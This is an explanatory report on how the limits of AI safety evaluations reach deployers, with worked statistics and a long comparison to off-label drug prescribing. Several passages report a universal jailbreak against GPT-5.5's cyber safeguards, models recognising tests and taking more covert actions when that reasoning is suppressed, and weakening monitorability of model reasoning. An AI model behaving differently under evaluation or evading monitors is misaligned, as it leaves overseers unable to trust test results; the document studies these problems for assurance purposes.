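# Stating the limits of an AI safety guarantee so that deployers heed them

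## What a safety guarantee covers and who has to act on its limits

Companies that develop AI systems usually test them for dangerous behaviour before release, and some let outside bodies test them too. The results support only the claim that a certain version of a system, with certain protections switched on, did not do certain harmful things in those tests. Other organisations then build the system into their own products and services, often for purposes and in settings that nobody tested. The safety of those products and services depends heavily on whether these organisations know the limits of the evidence and act on them.

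The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, tests the most advanced models for abilities that could help with, for instance, cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. It also tries to break the protections that developers have installed. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It offered companies its feedback without any warranty of accuracy, left release decisions to them, and said it lacked the capacity to test every released model. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, Buckley's (2024) summary for the trade association techUK, says the institute does not intend its evaluations as "stamps" for a safe or unsafe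 system. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* includes a passage in which the institute repeated the point in May 2024, alongside its first published test results. Elsewhere, the AI Security Institute explains that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification.

Buyers may still take the testing as reassurance. The business publication Raconteur suggests that procurement teams may at first have treated the institute as an easy way to tell which models had been through a government safety evaluation. The article advises that the organisation that deploys an AI service remains responsible for how the service behaves. Yet a few paragraphs later, it describes the institute as able to give models a "trusted vendor" stamp, which is more or less what the institute had said it does not do. Since an article meant to correct the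 misunderstanding partly repeats it, a busy buyer could also get it wrong.

Official publicity does not help much. In December 2025 the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's first report on trends in AI capabilities in a press release titled *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The release says clearly that the findings came from controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk, but its next paragraph speaks of "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable".

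A buyer also cannot assume that the institute tested the model on offer, because the institute has no legal power to demand access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days. A new Claude model from the developer Anthropic went without the institute's pre-release testing that month, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

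### The terms

The examples below are all about one invented web-hosting company, which runs a coding assistant for its customers on GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company or group that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others | OpenAI |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own work or product | The web-hosting company |
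| End user | The individual who uses what the deployer offers | A customer who asks the assistant to repair a web page |
| Safety guarantee | A claim, with tests or safeguards behind it, that a system will not cause a given harm under given conditions | "Through our hosted service, the model will not write working attack code for the public" |
| Safeguard | A measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour | A monitor that reads conversations and blocks requests for attack code |
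| Stated limit | Any published condition outside which the guarantee does not hold | "This applies only while the monitor is switched on" |
| Non-claim | An explicit statement that nobody has shown something, or that the provider does not promise it | "We have not tested the model's advice on payment security" |
| Intended use | The purpose, users and setting for which the provider gathered its evidence and offers the product | Helping people write and repair their own code |

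"Guarantee" is a stronger word than most providers would choose. OpenAI's documentation for its later GPT-5.6 models treats the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and claims safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. Anthropic, writing about Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", having raised its estimate a step because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. These are guarantees in the sense of the table, but they come in degrees and the provider can revise them.

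European law defines the roles a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except people using one privately. It also defines a "downstream provider" as a firm that integrates a model into an AI system and then supplies that system. The web-hosting company would probably count as a downstream provider, so it would have a provider's role towards its customers while depending on OpenAI for its knowledge of the model. The Act's term for intended use is "intended purpose", which is defined partly by the provider's instructions and technical documents and partly by its sales material and promotional statements. A salesperson who promises more than the engineers tested therefore widens the intended purpose to include untested uses.

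### From the evaluator's report to the end user

Most stated limits reach deployers through a system card (or model card), a document in which the provider reports a system's uses, test results and limitations. GPT-5.5's system card includes a limit that came from an outside evaluator.

Before the release, the UK institute tested the model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute to check again had a configuration problem, and the institute was "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration".

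That sentence is on page 42 of a 43-page card. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing it, but OpenAI (2026) describes the release in its introduction as carrying "our strongest set of safeguards to date", and someone who reads only that far won't learn of the institute's trouble. A more comforting result appears directly below the sentence on page 42. In separate campaigns with other outside testers, the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Both statements can be true, since different people tested different attacks, but the second does not fill the gap left by the first because it covers only the jailbreaks found in those campaigns.

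Suppose the web-hosting company wants to buy the model. Its procurement officer has to record on a questionnaire whether an independent body has tested the model for safety, and can truthfully answer yes. The form has no question about what the body was unable to confirm, so that limit is left out. Raconteur recommends that buyers treat AI like other security-critical software and check it more closely than an ordinary online subscription. The article also notes that the institute neither assesses a model's effects on a particular organisation or industry nor advises anyone on safe deployment, so someone at the company has to do that work.

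The contract goes to an engineer, who decides which version of the model to call, whether the assistant may run code as well as write it, and whether to add a second monitor in case the provider's safeguards fail. The sentence on page 42 should affect these decisions. But an engineer in a hurry will more likely read the programming instructions than the system card, and one who reads the card may miss later changes to it. OpenAI updated this card on April 24, 2026 to add information about safeguards for customers who, like the web-hosting company, build on the model through its programming interface. A copy saved before the update would lack that information.

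The person nearest the harm is sometimes the wrong audience for a limit. A customer with a broken web page cannot inspect or change the cyber safeguards, so an on-screen notice that they are unverified would be useless to that customer. It would be of some interest to the rare customer looking for attack code. In this case, the people who could act on the limit are the engineer and the procurement officer, who could demand a fresh test before signing.

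### Four points of failure

A limit can fail to change behaviour because the person who should act on it does not see it, does not understand it, does not believe it applies, or understands it and overrides it. Four companies could launch the same risky assistant, each for a different one of these reasons, and an outsider counting risky launches could not tell which reason applied to which company.

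In the simplest case, people never see the limit, as in the page 42 example. This also happens to the procurement officer who never receives the card and the engineer who joins the project a year after someone else read it.

Misunderstanding is harder to spot because the reader feels informed. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported tests of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on simulated computer networks that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that these tests could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. After two or three summaries, that conclusion can easily become a claim that the model cannot attack well-defended systems, which turns missing evidence into a reassuring finding. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take "unable to verify" on page 42 to mean that the final safeguards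 failed.

Some readers understand a limit but conclude that it does not apply to them. The web-hosting company's managers might reason that the warning about cyber safeguards is meant for security firms, that their customers are small shopkeepers rather than hackers, or that the provider must have fixed the problem since. Any of these could be correct. But a general statement leaves each reader to decide whether they are an exception, and the reader usually has a commercial reason to decide that they are.

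The remaining reader knows that the limit applies and goes ahead anyway. The engineer may have built a second monitor and tested it against the institute's kind of attack, in which case going ahead could be reasonable. Or the engineer may be under pressure because a competitor is launching next week. Repeating the limit in larger type won't help, because this reader already knows it. Changing the consequences of going ahead might help, as might a technical restriction that prevents it. For someone who never saw the limit, larger type in a better place might be enough. Studies of whether warnings work are therefore easier to interpret if the researchers also asked people what they had read, what they thought it meant and why they went ahead.

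### Why drug labels are the main comparison

Evidence about how deployers treat the limits of AI systems is recent and limited, but medicine has had the same problem for more than a century. In the United States, approval of a prescription drug is a safety guarantee with stated limits. To sell the drug, a manufacturer must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective for a specific use. Bodie (2021) explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a report for the US Congress, that an approval covers a particular illness in a particular group of patients, with the drug packaged and given in a set way. The FDA also approves the labelling, which is all the written material about the drug, including warnings and dosing instructions. In *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, the FDA tells patients that "safe" means the benefits outweigh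 the risks for a particular use, and that a safe drug may well have side effects.

Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs outside the limits on their labels. The FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, but the states regulate clinicians, and a licensed physician can prescribe an approved drug for any purpose, apart from a few tightly restricted drugs. This is called off-label use. Its AI counterpart is out-of-scope use, in which a deployer runs a system outside its stated limits. Bodie gives the examples of prescribing a drug to children when it was tested in adults, or prescribing it long-term when it was tested for eight weeks. Some fentanyl products are labeled only for patients who already tolerate opioids, and doctors have prescribed them to patients without that tolerance. Off-label use can also be good medicine, as it often is in cancer care. Estimates of how common it is range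 from 12% to 38% of prescriptions written in doctors' offices. Congress has regulated the content of drug labels since 1906, and has required proof of safety since 1938 and of effectiveness since 1962. Because prescriptions are recorded, researchers can look up what doctors did before and after a warning changed. Nobody has a comparable record for AI deployers.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because providers change their models all the time, so a stated limit can become too strict or too loose within months. An approved drug stays the same, and a manufacturer that wants to alter its dosage, packaging or labelling must inform the FDA and usually needs its permission. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, by contrast, lists two updates from October 2026 about a single model, GPT-6 Luna. Computer Weekly reported a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that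 even small changes can have unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour or undo its safety features.

The readers also differ, since a prescriber has medical training and a licence, while a company can deploy a model with no qualification in AI. A general-purpose model has no single approved use to depart from, because EU law defines it partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The provider writes the system card, and no agency with the FDA's powers approves it before release. Britain's AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it still does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute regards this as the central defect and argues that testing means little unless someone has the legal power to keep a product off the market.

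If trained doctors often carry on as before after reading standardised labels that a regulator has checked, an untrained buyer with a long technical report is unlikely to do better. But a doctor has to decide for each patient, whereas a deployer can build a limit into its software once and apply it to every user. The evidence on drug warnings is therefore probably a better guide to how people respond to written warnings than to what organisations could achieve if their engineers turned those warnings into restrictions.

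## Working out what the evidence does not cover

Someone has to work out what the limits are before anyone can write a warning or build a restriction. The procedure is to write the safety claim precisely, list the test conditions, compare those conditions with the deployments the provider can reasonably foresee, and record every difference as a limit.

Suppose a company sells a customer-service assistant to online shops and wants to claim that the assistant does not reveal one customer's data to another. The company trained the assistant on old support conversations full of names and addresses, which it could reveal. In 3,000 test conversations, the assistant disclosed no other customer's data. Each was a single question and answer in English, and the assistant had no tools, so it could not look anything up. One shop now expects 200,000 conversations a day. Some customers will write in Spanish,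 and the shop wants to connect the assistant to its order database.

### Writing the claim

"The assistant protects customers' privacy" is too vague to test. A better claim would be "When version 2.1 of the assistant has no tools and a customer asks it a single question in English, it does not reveal another customer's name, contact details or orders." Even this leaves some questions open, such as whether confirming that someone has an account counts as disclosure.

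Published claims can be much looser. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, collected 74 claims from the card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. The card did not list the requirements these claims were supposed to satisfy, so the researchers inferred 22. One requirement, about chemical and biological capabilities, drew on 29 of the claims. Fairness and multilingual support each had one piece of evidence. For fairness, the card named a bias benchmark and gave the raw scores without defining fairness. On users' emotional dependence, OpenAI stated only that it intended to do more research.

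That is one card, and other readers might count differently. But the researchers' list shows how much readers have to guess when a card is loosely worded. One of their 22 requirements reads "GPT-5 shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a risk. If three specialists could draw that conclusion after meeting for about ten hours, a procurement officer has little chance of interpreting the card correctly.

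A precise claim also has to state the scoring method. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and method of deciding whether a response is unsafe. They gave all the prompts to 13 open models and scored every response by all five methods. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer classified 97% of the responses as unsafe, while another scorer classified only about 12% of them as unsafe. Changing the scorer generally changed the results more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the finding as suggestive.

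The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed least on privacy, with an average correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.84 for fraud. This is partly because "privacy" covers several things. Some of the disputed prompts asked for help obtaining private information, such as through surveillance cameras. A model could refuse all of those and still recite a stranger's address from its training data, so a good "privacy" score on such a benchmark would give little support to the company's claim.

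The company must also say what it is counting, such as prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful result for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so they need to know the rate of harmful responses, which readers can't calculate from the card.

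### Listing the test conditions

A 2026 proposal gives a reasonable checklist for the second step. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to demand a scope statement from any paper that claims an advanced model is safe enough. The statement has four parts:

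- the system that the researchers evaluated, including whether it was a training version, a launch candidate or the version in actual use
- the test environment, such as an offline test or a live service
- the components that were present, including monitors, filters and human review
- the remaining uncertainty, such as errors by the software that scored the responses

If the statement is missing or vague, readers should treat the claim as limited in scope. Under the proposal, authors would also list each safety claim separately and "right-scale" it by narrowing the conclusion to what the available evidence can support.

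Its appendix includes an invented example in which a company tests a model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the scope statement, the testers had relaxed the model's refusals, switched off all the other safeguards and run the test offline. The model had no tools for acting as an agent, and nobody had estimated the scorer's error rate. A deployer could use these details. But a neighbouring claim in the same example states that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, although that is an increase. This is only a wording mistake, but it shows that a claim can include a scope, a percentage and a confidence interval and still state the result backwards.

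For the customer-service assistant, the statement would specify that version 2.1 was tested offline on questions the company's staff wrote, without tools or a filter on its replies, and that a program searched those replies for personal data. It would also state, under uncertainty, that nobody knows how many disclosures the program missed or how closely the staff's questions resemble those of real customers.

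The number of times the testers asked each question is also easy to leave out. A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that repeating fixed prompts produced failures about 5.5% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. With only a few repetitions, the estimated failure rate had been close to zero. If the company asked each question once, its scope statement should include that.

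The proposal is for conference papers, so it would not bind a company that publishes its own system card. A scope statement also describes only the test, so somebody else has to describe the deployment before the two can be compared.

### What 3,000 clean conversations can support

A test that finds no disclosures puts an upper bound on the disclosure rate within the tested conditions. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no disclosure in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. It is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or about 0.1%.

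*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the rate by the number of conversations. At 200,000 similar conversations a day, the test does not rule out as many as 200 disclosures a day at the shop.

The figure of 200 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But a clean test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the assistant disclosed data in one conversation in 10,000, the company would still have a 74% chance of a clean test, and the shop would have about 20 disclosures a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the company would need around 600,000 clean conversations, which is three full days of the shop's traffic.

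It may be possible to learn about rare failures with fewer test queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the answer they got was harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is impressive for such a small sample, but for the shop, an error of that size could mean 200 disclosures a day instead of 20.

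The 0.1% bound assumes that the test conversations were independent and representative of the shop's conversations. The company should print both assumptions beside the bound.

Test results are not independent when many of the questions are variations on a few themes. Suppose the company's staff wrote 120 questions and produced 25 versions of each. If the assistant handles one version safely, it will probably handle the other 24 safely too, so they add less information than 24 new questions would. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or about 680 disclosures a day. Kaur recommends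 calculating the published figure with a proper statistical model of the clustering.

Failures seem to cluster in practice. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on the same clinical questions. All 34 got one particular question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. Results from a test without that question would have looked much better, however many versions of the other questions it included.

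The assumption that the test conversations are representative is harder to defend. Kaur points out that a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the test conversations to those in deployment. Every failure could come from a type of question that hardly ever appeared in the test but appears constantly in use. At the shop, for example, a customer might give a neighbour's order number by mistake. If the company's staff never thought of that, their 3,000 successes provide no evidence about how the system would handle it.

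Averages can also hide areas with little data. Drug researchers apply the rule of three separately to patient groups, such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of how to investigate suspected side effects. The company could apply it separately to each topic. If only 150 of its questions were about returned goods, the bound for returns would be 3/150, or 2%.

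A count of zero failures is only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence about harm from medical treatments, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The company could plant 100 known disclosures among the test replies and see how many its program finds. If the program finds only 60, the company should correct the bound before anyone relies on it.

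### Four kinds of limit

The third and fourth steps compare the test with the deployment. Suppose the company also ran a separate trial in which testers pasted long email threads into the chat, and the assistant revealed another customer's address. The comparison for the shop would then look like this.

| Feature | What the company tested | What the shop plans | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English only | English and Spanish | Never tested, for Spanish |
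| Order database | No access | Full access | Never tested |
| Pasted emails | The assistant revealed an address | Customers may paste them | Tested and failed |
| Length | One question and one answer | Often several exchanges | Tested under other conditions |
| Version | 2.1 | 2.1, then whatever replaces it | Valid only until the system changes |

The evidence does not cover Spanish conversations or database access. The company has no results from which to calculate a bound for either, so it would be wrong to apply the 0.1% bound or a somewhat higher one to be cautious. Database access also creates a new way to fail, because the assistant could now open the wrong customer's record. When it was tested, it could only repeat something from its training data.

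The AI Security Institute (AISI) has encountered a similar problem in cybersecurity. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area doesn't show how much the model could help in the others.

"Tested under other conditions" is for cases where the evidence is relevant to the deployment but applying it requires an assumption. The first exchange of a long conversation resembles the company's test, so the result probably applies there. By the tenth exchange, the customer has supplied a good deal of text that no test conversation contained. Deciding between this category and "never tested" takes judgement. A limit belongs here if the company can state the assumption needed to apply the result and give a reason to believe it. Otherwise, it belongs under "never tested".

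The last kind goes out of date without anyone at the shop noticing. AISI lists changes that may call for a new test, including new tools such as web search, extra training for a particular field, and the ability to take in longer texts. The deployer makes some of these changes, while others happen outside both companies, such as when a researcher publishes a new way around a model's safeguards. Because a claim can go out of date even when nobody has touched the system, it needs a test date as well as a version number. Testers may also have worked on a "proxy" model that was ready before the final one, in which case the claim was already out of date at release. AISI says it is an open scientific question how similar a proxy must be to the final model.

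### Why readers confuse "never tested" with "failed"

The usual phrases can mean either that a use was not tested or that it failed testing. "Not validated for Spanish" could mean that the company never tried Spanish, or that it tried and the assistant leaked an address. A "No" in the "Approved" column of a procurement form is just as ambiguous. A provider that has a failure to report also has a motive to use the vaguer "not validated", because it sounds better than "failed".

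Readers fill the gap with their own expectations. A buyer who assumes that any competent company would have tested Spanish may take the phrase as a polite admission of failure. Another buyer, who has heard of no complaints from Spanish speakers, may take it as a formality. But how much the absence of complaints shows depends on how many people had the chance to complain. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no resident who responds reports a burglary. If 99% of residents responded, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% did, we can't conclude much.

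The mistake matters because the two limits call for different actions. If nobody has tested the assistant in Spanish, the shop can ask for a test, which the assistant may well pass. If the assistant has leaked an address from a pasted email, the shop should block pasted emails until the company fixes the fault and tests again. A shop that confuses the two could turn away Spanish-speaking customers for no reason, or launch a feature that the company already knows is faulty.

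The GPT-5.5 system card reports both a jailbreak that worked and a final configuration that the institute could not check. Summarizing both as "problems with the safeguards" obscures the difference between a known failure and an unverified configuration.

### When a model recognises the test

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so being tested is itself one of the conditions under which the evidence was gathered. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers the published evidence of this. Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive behaviour, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

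A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. Experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research come closer to showing that recognition does change behaviour. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, the model took more covert actions against its instructions. Their training had made such actions rarer, but it had also made the model more aware of its situation, which may explain part of the improvement.

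The evaluation differential is a behaviour's rate in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. Suppose a provider's test finds covert scheming in 5% of cases, and the provider claims that the deployment rate is at most 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

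A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average misbehavior rate, 50%, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. To tell them apart, someone has to measure the two settings separately, because running more of the same tests would only produce the same average.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by what survives:

- A *stable* claim survives as it stands. That a model *can* do something is usually a stable claim, because one success proves it.
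- A *degraded* claim survives in a weaker form. This often happens to claims about how frequently a model does something.
- An *inverted* claim is one that the evidence suggests is false in deployment, like the 10% claim above, and the provider should withdraw it.
- An *undetermined* claim is one for which nobody has been able to estimate the differential.

Readers could easily confuse "undetermined" with "inverted", for the same reasons they confuse an untested use with a failed one. The proposed audit therefore ends in a report that prints the original claim beside the restricted one and gives the reason for the restriction and the model version. For the assistant, the restricted claim might read: "Version 2.1 revealed no other customer's data in 3,000 test questions written by our staff. We have not measured whether this holds with real customers."

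So far the researchers have applied their method only to published incidents and have taken no new measurements. Those incidents lacked a matching test under realistic conditions, which the method needs. The online shop could run such a test fairly easily by replaying real customer questions with the personal details replaced. For a test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon, there may be no ordinary use to compare with the test, in which case the claim would have to stay undetermined.

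### Limits that are hard to state

Comparing a test with a deployment works when someone can name the difference, but some limits concern things the testers may not know they missed.

Tests can fail to predict a sudden jump in capability. If every task is far too hard for today's models, they all score zero, and testers get no warning that the next model is about to succeed. AISI tries to reduce this problem by giving partial credit and splitting hard tasks into stages, so that testers can see a model getting closer. Even then, a score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Users may get more out of it with better prompts, additional training or new tools, and AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to have come close to measuring a model's full ability. The provider can still publish a useful limit by stating which methods the testers tried, for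 how long, and how near the model came to succeeding. A later tester can check the claim "We did not find this ability in two weeks of expert testing", whereas saying that the model lacks the ability goes further than the evidence.

Another gap affects guarantees that depend on monitoring. Many advanced models write out some of their reasoning before they act, and a provider may use a second model to read that reasoning and stop harmful actions. The less informative the reasoning is, the weaker such a guarantee becomes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

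This limit is hard to quantify because the monitoring methods are new. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many of them as "poorly understood". A provider can at least disclose that its guarantee depends on readable reasoning, give the date and model version of the last check, and commit to repeating the check before each release. If the next model's reasoning is less informative, deployers will then know which guarantee no longer holds.

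## Foreseeing use outside the stated limits

A provider with a long list of limits can't test, block or warn about everything on it, so it has to predict which limits deployers will cross. Studies of off-label prescribing show what to look for.

### How often doctors go off-label, and with what harm

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) examined the use of 160 commonly prescribed drugs in nationally representative US data from 2001. It classed each combination of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support. About 21% of uses were off-label, an estimated 150 million that year, and 73% of those had little or no support. So roughly 15% of all uses were both off-label and poorly supported.

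The off-label share varied widely between drugs. It was 46% for anticonvulsants as a group and 83% for one of them, gabapentin. A prediction for gabapentin based on the overall rate would have been too low by a factor of four.

Researchers in Quebec had better data, because primary care doctors there used an electronic record system that made them enter the reason for every new prescription. In the doctoral thesis *Novel use of electronic health record (EHR) to estimate the prevalence*, Eguale (2012) analysed 253,347 of these prescriptions and found that 11% were off-label. The two studies covered different drugs and counted differently, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Canadian doctors are twice as careful. The share of off-label use without strong evidence was similar, at 79% in Quebec.

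Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, used the Quebec records to follow 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Patients had 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of on-label use and 21.7 per 10,000 person-months of off-label use without strong evidence, or about one extra event for every 90 years of treatment. After adjustment for other risk factors, off-label use without strong evidence carried a 54% higher risk than on-label use.

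Off-label use backed by strong evidence was much safer. Its adjusted risk was 10% higher than that of on-label use, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% lower to 38% higher, so a moderate extra risk remains possible, although the researchers describe the two risks as the same.

These patients were not randomly assigned to off-label treatment. Dreischulte, a commentator quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, said that such patients are probably more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why the original trials excluded them. That could account for some of the gap in adverse event rates between on-label and off-label use. It would explain less of the gap between well-supported and poorly supported off-label use, unless patients in the poorly supported group were even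 frailer.

Some off-label harm is beyond dispute. In the 1990s doctors prescribed fenfluramine and phentermine together for obesity, an unapproved combination known as fen-phen, and it damaged patients' heart valves. Eguale gives this example in McGill University's *How common is off-label drug prescription?*

### Why doctors do it

Some doctors do not know which uses a drug's label covers. Chen, Wynia and colleagues (2009), in *U.S. physician knowledge of the FDA-approved indications and evidence base*, sent a questionnaire to 1,199 primary care physicians and psychiatrists, and 47% replied. Respondents said whether the FDA had approved each of 14 pairings of a drug with a use. The average physician was right about 55% of them, little better than chance, and about 60% for drugs they had prescribed in the past year. Physicians were more likely to believe that the FDA had approved a use when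 the evidence for it was better (a rank correlation of 0.74). Many were probably guessing at the label from what they had heard about the drug.

That shortcut works fairly well on average but badly in some dangerous cases. According to UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* (2009), 41% of the physicians believed the FDA had approved at least one use with uncertain or no supporting evidence. For example, 13% of all respondents wrongly thought it had approved the antipsychotic quetiapine for agitated patients with dementia. Among those who had prescribed it for that purpose, the figure was 19%, even though an FDA advisory at the time urged caution about this use. The mistake may have led them to prescribe the drug, or prescribing it may have made the use seem approved.

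Other doctors know the label and value it, but prescribe off-label anyway. In a 2019 survey of 2,000 US prescribers, Price, O'Donoghue and colleagues (*What influences healthcare providers' prescribing decisions?*, 2021) found that over 80% thought it important that the FDA had approved a drug for the use they were considering, yet 63% prescribed off-label sometimes or often. Only about 3% to 6% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but it is plausible that prescribers value FDA approval and still prescribe off-label. Reminding these prescribers what the label covers would do little to change what they prescribe.

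Many people who use a product outside its stated limits have no approved alternative. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (2022) reports interviews with 70 US oncologists and primary care physicians. Some had gone ahead with an off-label use after seeing unfavourable evidence about it, and their most common explanation was that the patient had no other options.

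Habit is harder to measure. In Eguale's data, doctors prescribed drugs approved before 1981 off-label 17% of the time, compared with 8% for drugs approved after 1995. Doctors form habits around old drugs, but researchers have also had longer to find good new uses for them. Almost half of the physicians interviewed had learned about off-label uses from colleagues, who could pass on either habits or good new uses. Doctors who scored five points higher on a questionnaire about their attachment to evidence had only 7% lower odds of prescribing off-label.

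Payment rules can discourage off-label prescribing or encourage it. In Quebec, only 2.9% of prescriptions were off-label when the formulary, the list of drugs an insurer will pay for, restricted the drug. US Medicare must pay for off-label cancer treatments that an officially recognised reference work lists as medically accepted, so doctors have less financial reason to stay on-label.

Promotion can work against a label. *Randomized Study of Providing Evidence Context to Mitigate Physician Misinterpretation* (2019) surveyed 686 US cardiologists, internists and endocrinologists about Vascepa, a prescription fish oil. The FDA had approved it for very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. After the manufacturer sued, the agency let the company promote the drug for a wider group of patients already taking statins. Of the doctors who had received information about this use from the company,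 38% had prescribed the drug for it, compared with 7% of the others. Companies tend to visit the doctors most likely to be interested, so promotion may not have caused the whole difference. The survey also found more off-label prescribing among doctors who worked for drug companies as speakers, consultants or trial investigators.

A narrow label is a warning sign that a product is likely to be used outside it. In Quebec, drugs with one or two approved uses had an off-label rate of 15.7%, compared with 6.7% for drugs with three or four. Part of the reason is that when a regulator approves fewer uses, more of what doctors want to do falls outside them. The same is true when an AI provider states a very narrow intended use for a model that can do many other things.

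### The case for going outside the label

A drug label records what the manufacturer studied and submitted, and it can fall years behind medical knowledge. Shea, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *Outdated Prescription Drug Labeling*, compared the labels of 43 cancer drugs with the uses that expert panels recommended in a leading reference work. For 34 drugs, the panels strongly agreed on at least one use that was missing from the label. Oxaliplatin had gained no new labelled use since 2004, but the panels recommended it for 38 off-label uses, many of them in other cancers.

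A drug's label can omit well-accepted uses because the manufacturer has to apply to add each one and has no duty to do so. Once cheap generic copies are on sale, the manufacturer has little to gain from paying for an application. Drugs with generic competition had an average of 13.7 well-accepted off-label uses, compared with 3.8 for other drugs. A doctor who refused to go beyond the label would therefore deny some cancer patients a treatment that most specialists recommend.

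However, agreement among specialists is weaker than proof. Only 26 of the 253 off-label uses in the comparison had the top grade of evidence, and most of the others rested on lower-level evidence plus panel consensus. *OHSU Researchers Find Some Costly, Recommended Cancer Treatments Lack Evidence* (The Lund Report, 2018) describes research at Oregon Health & Science University which concluded that the same panels often recommend expensive new drugs on flimsy evidence.

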